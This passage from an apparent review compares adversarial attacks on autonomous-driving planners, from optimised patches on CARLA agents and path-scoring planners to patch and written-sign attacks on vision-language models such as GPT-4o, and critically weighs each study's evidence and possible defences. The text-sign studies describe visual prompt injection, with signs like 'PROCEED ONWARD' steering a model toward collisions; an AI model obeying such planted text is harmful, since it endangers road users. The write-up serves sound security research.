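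When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the same patches made the car leave its lane. Since nothing else had changed, this is good evidence that the rules had protected the car. NEAT still made the turn without its rules, probably because its controller smoothed out the error. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's GPS rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. They show no steering result for Rails.

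The rule didn't prevent the stops, possibly because it checks direction, and a car that stops in its lane is still pointing the right way.

These tests covered only two locations, and the researchers turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the attacks easier. The agents date from 2021 and 2022, and many competitors also use lidar.

### Choosing from a list of paths

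Newer planners often score a fixed set of candidate paths and follow the one with the highest score. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four of these planners with a method called DERAIL. One of them, DiffusionDrive, starts from a small set of typical paths and refines them in two steps. The other three are versions of GTRS that score between 4,096 and 16,384 ready-made paths. None of the four checks the chosen path for collisions afterwards.

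To make the car choose a dangerous path over a safe one, the attacker has to overcome the margin between their scores, as with a classifier's labels. Suppose a path that brakes behind a van scores 7.2 and one that drives into it scores 6.9. Lowering the first score by 0.2 and raising the second by 0.2 is enough to overcome the 0.3 margin and change the choice. A slightly wrong distance normally causes a slightly wrong braking command, but when a system chooses among scored paths, a small change in the features can switch it to a different path.

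The researchers had full knowledge of each planner and optimised patches to make it favour paths in which the car drives forward aggressively, moves sideways or brakes suddenly. They pasted each patch digitally onto the nearest suitable vehicle, 5 to 10 metres ahead, covering half the vehicle's width and half its height. The test wasn't closed-loop, because it simulated the car following the chosen path but produced no new camera images along the way.

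The table shows how the patch changed the share of scenes with a collision and how far it lowered the overall driving score. A *log* is one recorded drive.

| Planner | Collisions, one log | Fall in score, one log | Collisions, all logs | Fall in score, all logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 16.7% → 33.3% | 18.5% | 1.3% → 13.6% | 13.4% |
| GTRS-DP | 8.3% → 25.0% | 15.2% | 9.3% → 10.7% | 2.9% |
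| GTRS-Aug | 16.7% → 25.0% | 10.2% | 2.6% → 9.1% | 7.4% |
| GTRS-Dense | 8.3% → 33.3% | 26.2% | 0.7% → 2.9% | 3.3% |

Bouzidi and colleagues count any fall in the score, however small, as a success. They report a 100% success rate for optimised patterns on all four planners in the single log, but a random pattern also succeeded 100% of the time on two of them. On one of those two, it lowered the score by only 0.01%. Across all logs, random patterns succeeded 42% to 55% of the time and optimised ones 51% to 69%.

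The single log was also unusually difficult. Even without a patch, three of the four planners collided far more often in it than across all logs. Its collision rates are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests it contained only 12 scenes. If so, GTRS-Aug's increase would be a single extra collision.

The ranking of planners in this log is also misleading. GTRS-Dense's score fell the most here, but its fall was one of the smallest across all logs. One striking drive can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it works or which planner is most exposed.

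The paper attributes the weaker results across all logs to the difficulty of making one patch work in many different scenes. But according to its appendix, the researchers designed a separate patch for each log and tested it on the same scenes. The averages may therefore still overstate how well a patch would work on a road the attacker hadn't recorded.

In the single log, the patches caused frontal collisions but never sent a car off the road or the wrong way. Across all logs, the off-road and wrong-way rates changed by little more than one percentage point. Faint noise over the whole front camera image did send cars off the road, in 10% to 60% of scenes. A patch on the vehicle ahead seems better suited to making the planner ignore that vehicle than to causing these other errors.

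The noise attacks hardly transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, which process images at different resolutions and use different feature extractors. They transferred slightly better within the GTRS family.

### Planners that describe the scene

An attacker can try to make a vision-language model produce a particular sentence. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in CARLA. In one scenario, a one-metre-square patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, a two-by-one-metre patch on a billboard was meant to make it recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

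The search needed only the model's answers and took about 6,000 queries per patch. It favored patterns that brought the answer closer in meaning to a target sentence, such as a statement that the road was clear. The models recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76% of frames, compared with 4% to 6% without the attack.

The models also mentioned the pedestrian less often. Dolphins did so in 21% of frames, down from 92%. LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames but recommended the dangerous action in 68%, so by these counts it did both in at least 16% of frames. The true overlap could be smaller, because the keyword search also counted the word "crossing", which could describe an empty crosswalk. If the overlap is real, detecting a pedestrian is not enough to make such a planner brake.

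The highway result is harder to accept. Fernandez and colleagues report that the attacks failed beyond 30 metres, but also that 76% to 82% of highway frames produced dangerous recommendations. The billboard was visible from 80 metres, and a car at 85 km/h covers the last 30 metres in 1.3 seconds, which is only two or three frames at their sampling rate. The paper also gives no result for an ordinary advertisement in the same place, and it measures recommendations rather than crashes.

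In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make general-purpose models, rather than driving systems, report a stop sign that wasn't there. They used three openly available image encoders to optimise a patch covering about 1% of a street image, so that the image's features resembled those of a picture of a stop sign. They then tested the patch on models whose workings they didn't know.

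When researchers asked which object would most influence the car's next decision, GPT-4o's answer matched the false stop sign for 40.3% of 992 images, compared with 26.1% for GPT-4.1 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. When they asked what the car should do next, GPT-4o chose an action because of the false sign in 37.4% of cases.

The printed version was much weaker. In ten real scenes, it fooled the most vulnerable of the four tested models three times, GPT-4o twice and Claude Sonnet 4 once. The researchers also designed each digital patch for one image, whereas a moving car keeps recording new ones. The digital rates are therefore weak evidence of how well a patch would work throughout a car's approach, although they show that a small pattern can transfer to a commercial model.

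### Signs that the model can read

An attacker may not need a strange pattern if the model can read text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put short written instructions on signs in the camera's view. A language model proposed phrases, which the researchers tested on the target model. A second search then chose the best combination of phrase, letter colour and background colour.

The researchers tested the signs on DriveLM, an agent that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about six camera images. With GPT-4o as the model, the agent chose the action the attacker wanted in 82% of images that they hadn't used to design the signs, compared with 2% without a sign. With the open model InternVL, the signs raised the share from 33% to 51%.

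Another test used printed signs and a small robot car with a second robot blocking its way. GPT-4o output a command to proceed in 88% of photographs when the sign was on the second robot and in 93% when it was beside that robot, compared with 4% without a sign. One answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but treated the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as an indication that it was safe.

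A written sign exploits the model's ability to read, which engineers gave it on purpose, whereas a conventional patch exploits features that mean nothing to a person and may be specific to one network. The words keep their meaning as long as the camera can resolve them, regardless of exact pixel values or printed colours, and other models can read them too. People can also read the sign, which is a disadvantage for the attacker, although Chinese, Spanish and mixed-language signs worked as well.

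The signs' appearance still affects whether they work. A sign reading "Proceed" failed in one scene until the researchers changed its colours. In a test with GPT-4o as DriveLM's model, optimising both wording and colours gave a success rate of 84%, compared with 66% for well-chosen phrases in plain colours and 58% for a randomly chosen phrase in optimised colours. The signs therefore partly resemble adversarial patches, but their wording accounts for much of their success.

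Filtering out all text would stop these attacks, but a car also needs to read genuine signs and messages from road workers. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that mistook an advertisement for an instruction and turned right. When told to drive forward with a "Road Closed" sign ahead, a model without the paper's proposed defence ignored the sign and drove on. The defence compares the text with the rest of the scene. In a drone test, it rejected the words "Safe to land" on a roof because there were people there.

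### Do fewer modules mean fewer checks?

One argument against end-to-end planning is that removing modules leaves fewer chances to catch an error. In a modular system, a tracker can keep a van in the object list after the detector has lost it. The four planners that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked do not check the path after choosing it. Two of them do score each path separately for collisions and for staying on the road, but they compute these scores from the same camera features that the patch has altered.

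An attacker can target the path that an end-to-end planner outputs, which affects the car's movement more directly than a depth map does. In DERAIL's digital tests, noise aimed at the final path lowered DiffusionDrive's driving score by 60%. Noise designed only to disrupt the image features did not harm the score. That result gives some support to the argument that end-to-end planners are harder to attack because they offer no single detection score or distance estimate to target.

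The CARLA agents show that an end-to-end network can still have checks around it. TCP's GPS rule blocked the steering attacks because it used information that the patch couldn't change. The rule couldn't prevent a needless stop, and a GPS route doesn't show whether a van is in the way. Preventing the frontal collisions in the DERAIL tests would require a separate check, such as emergency braking with its own radar. A manoeuvre's exposure therefore depends partly on whether the car can check the planner's decision against an independent source.

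None of these experiments attacked a production car, and Wong and colleagues know of no deployed system that uses the agents they tested. Bouzidi and colleagues write that commercial-grade systems already include generative planners, and name Waymo's MotionDiffuser and Nvidia's Cosmos. But MotionDiffuser is a research method for predicting how other road users will move, and Cosmos is a family of models for simulating physical scenes, so neither shows that a car on public roads chooses its path the way these four planners do.
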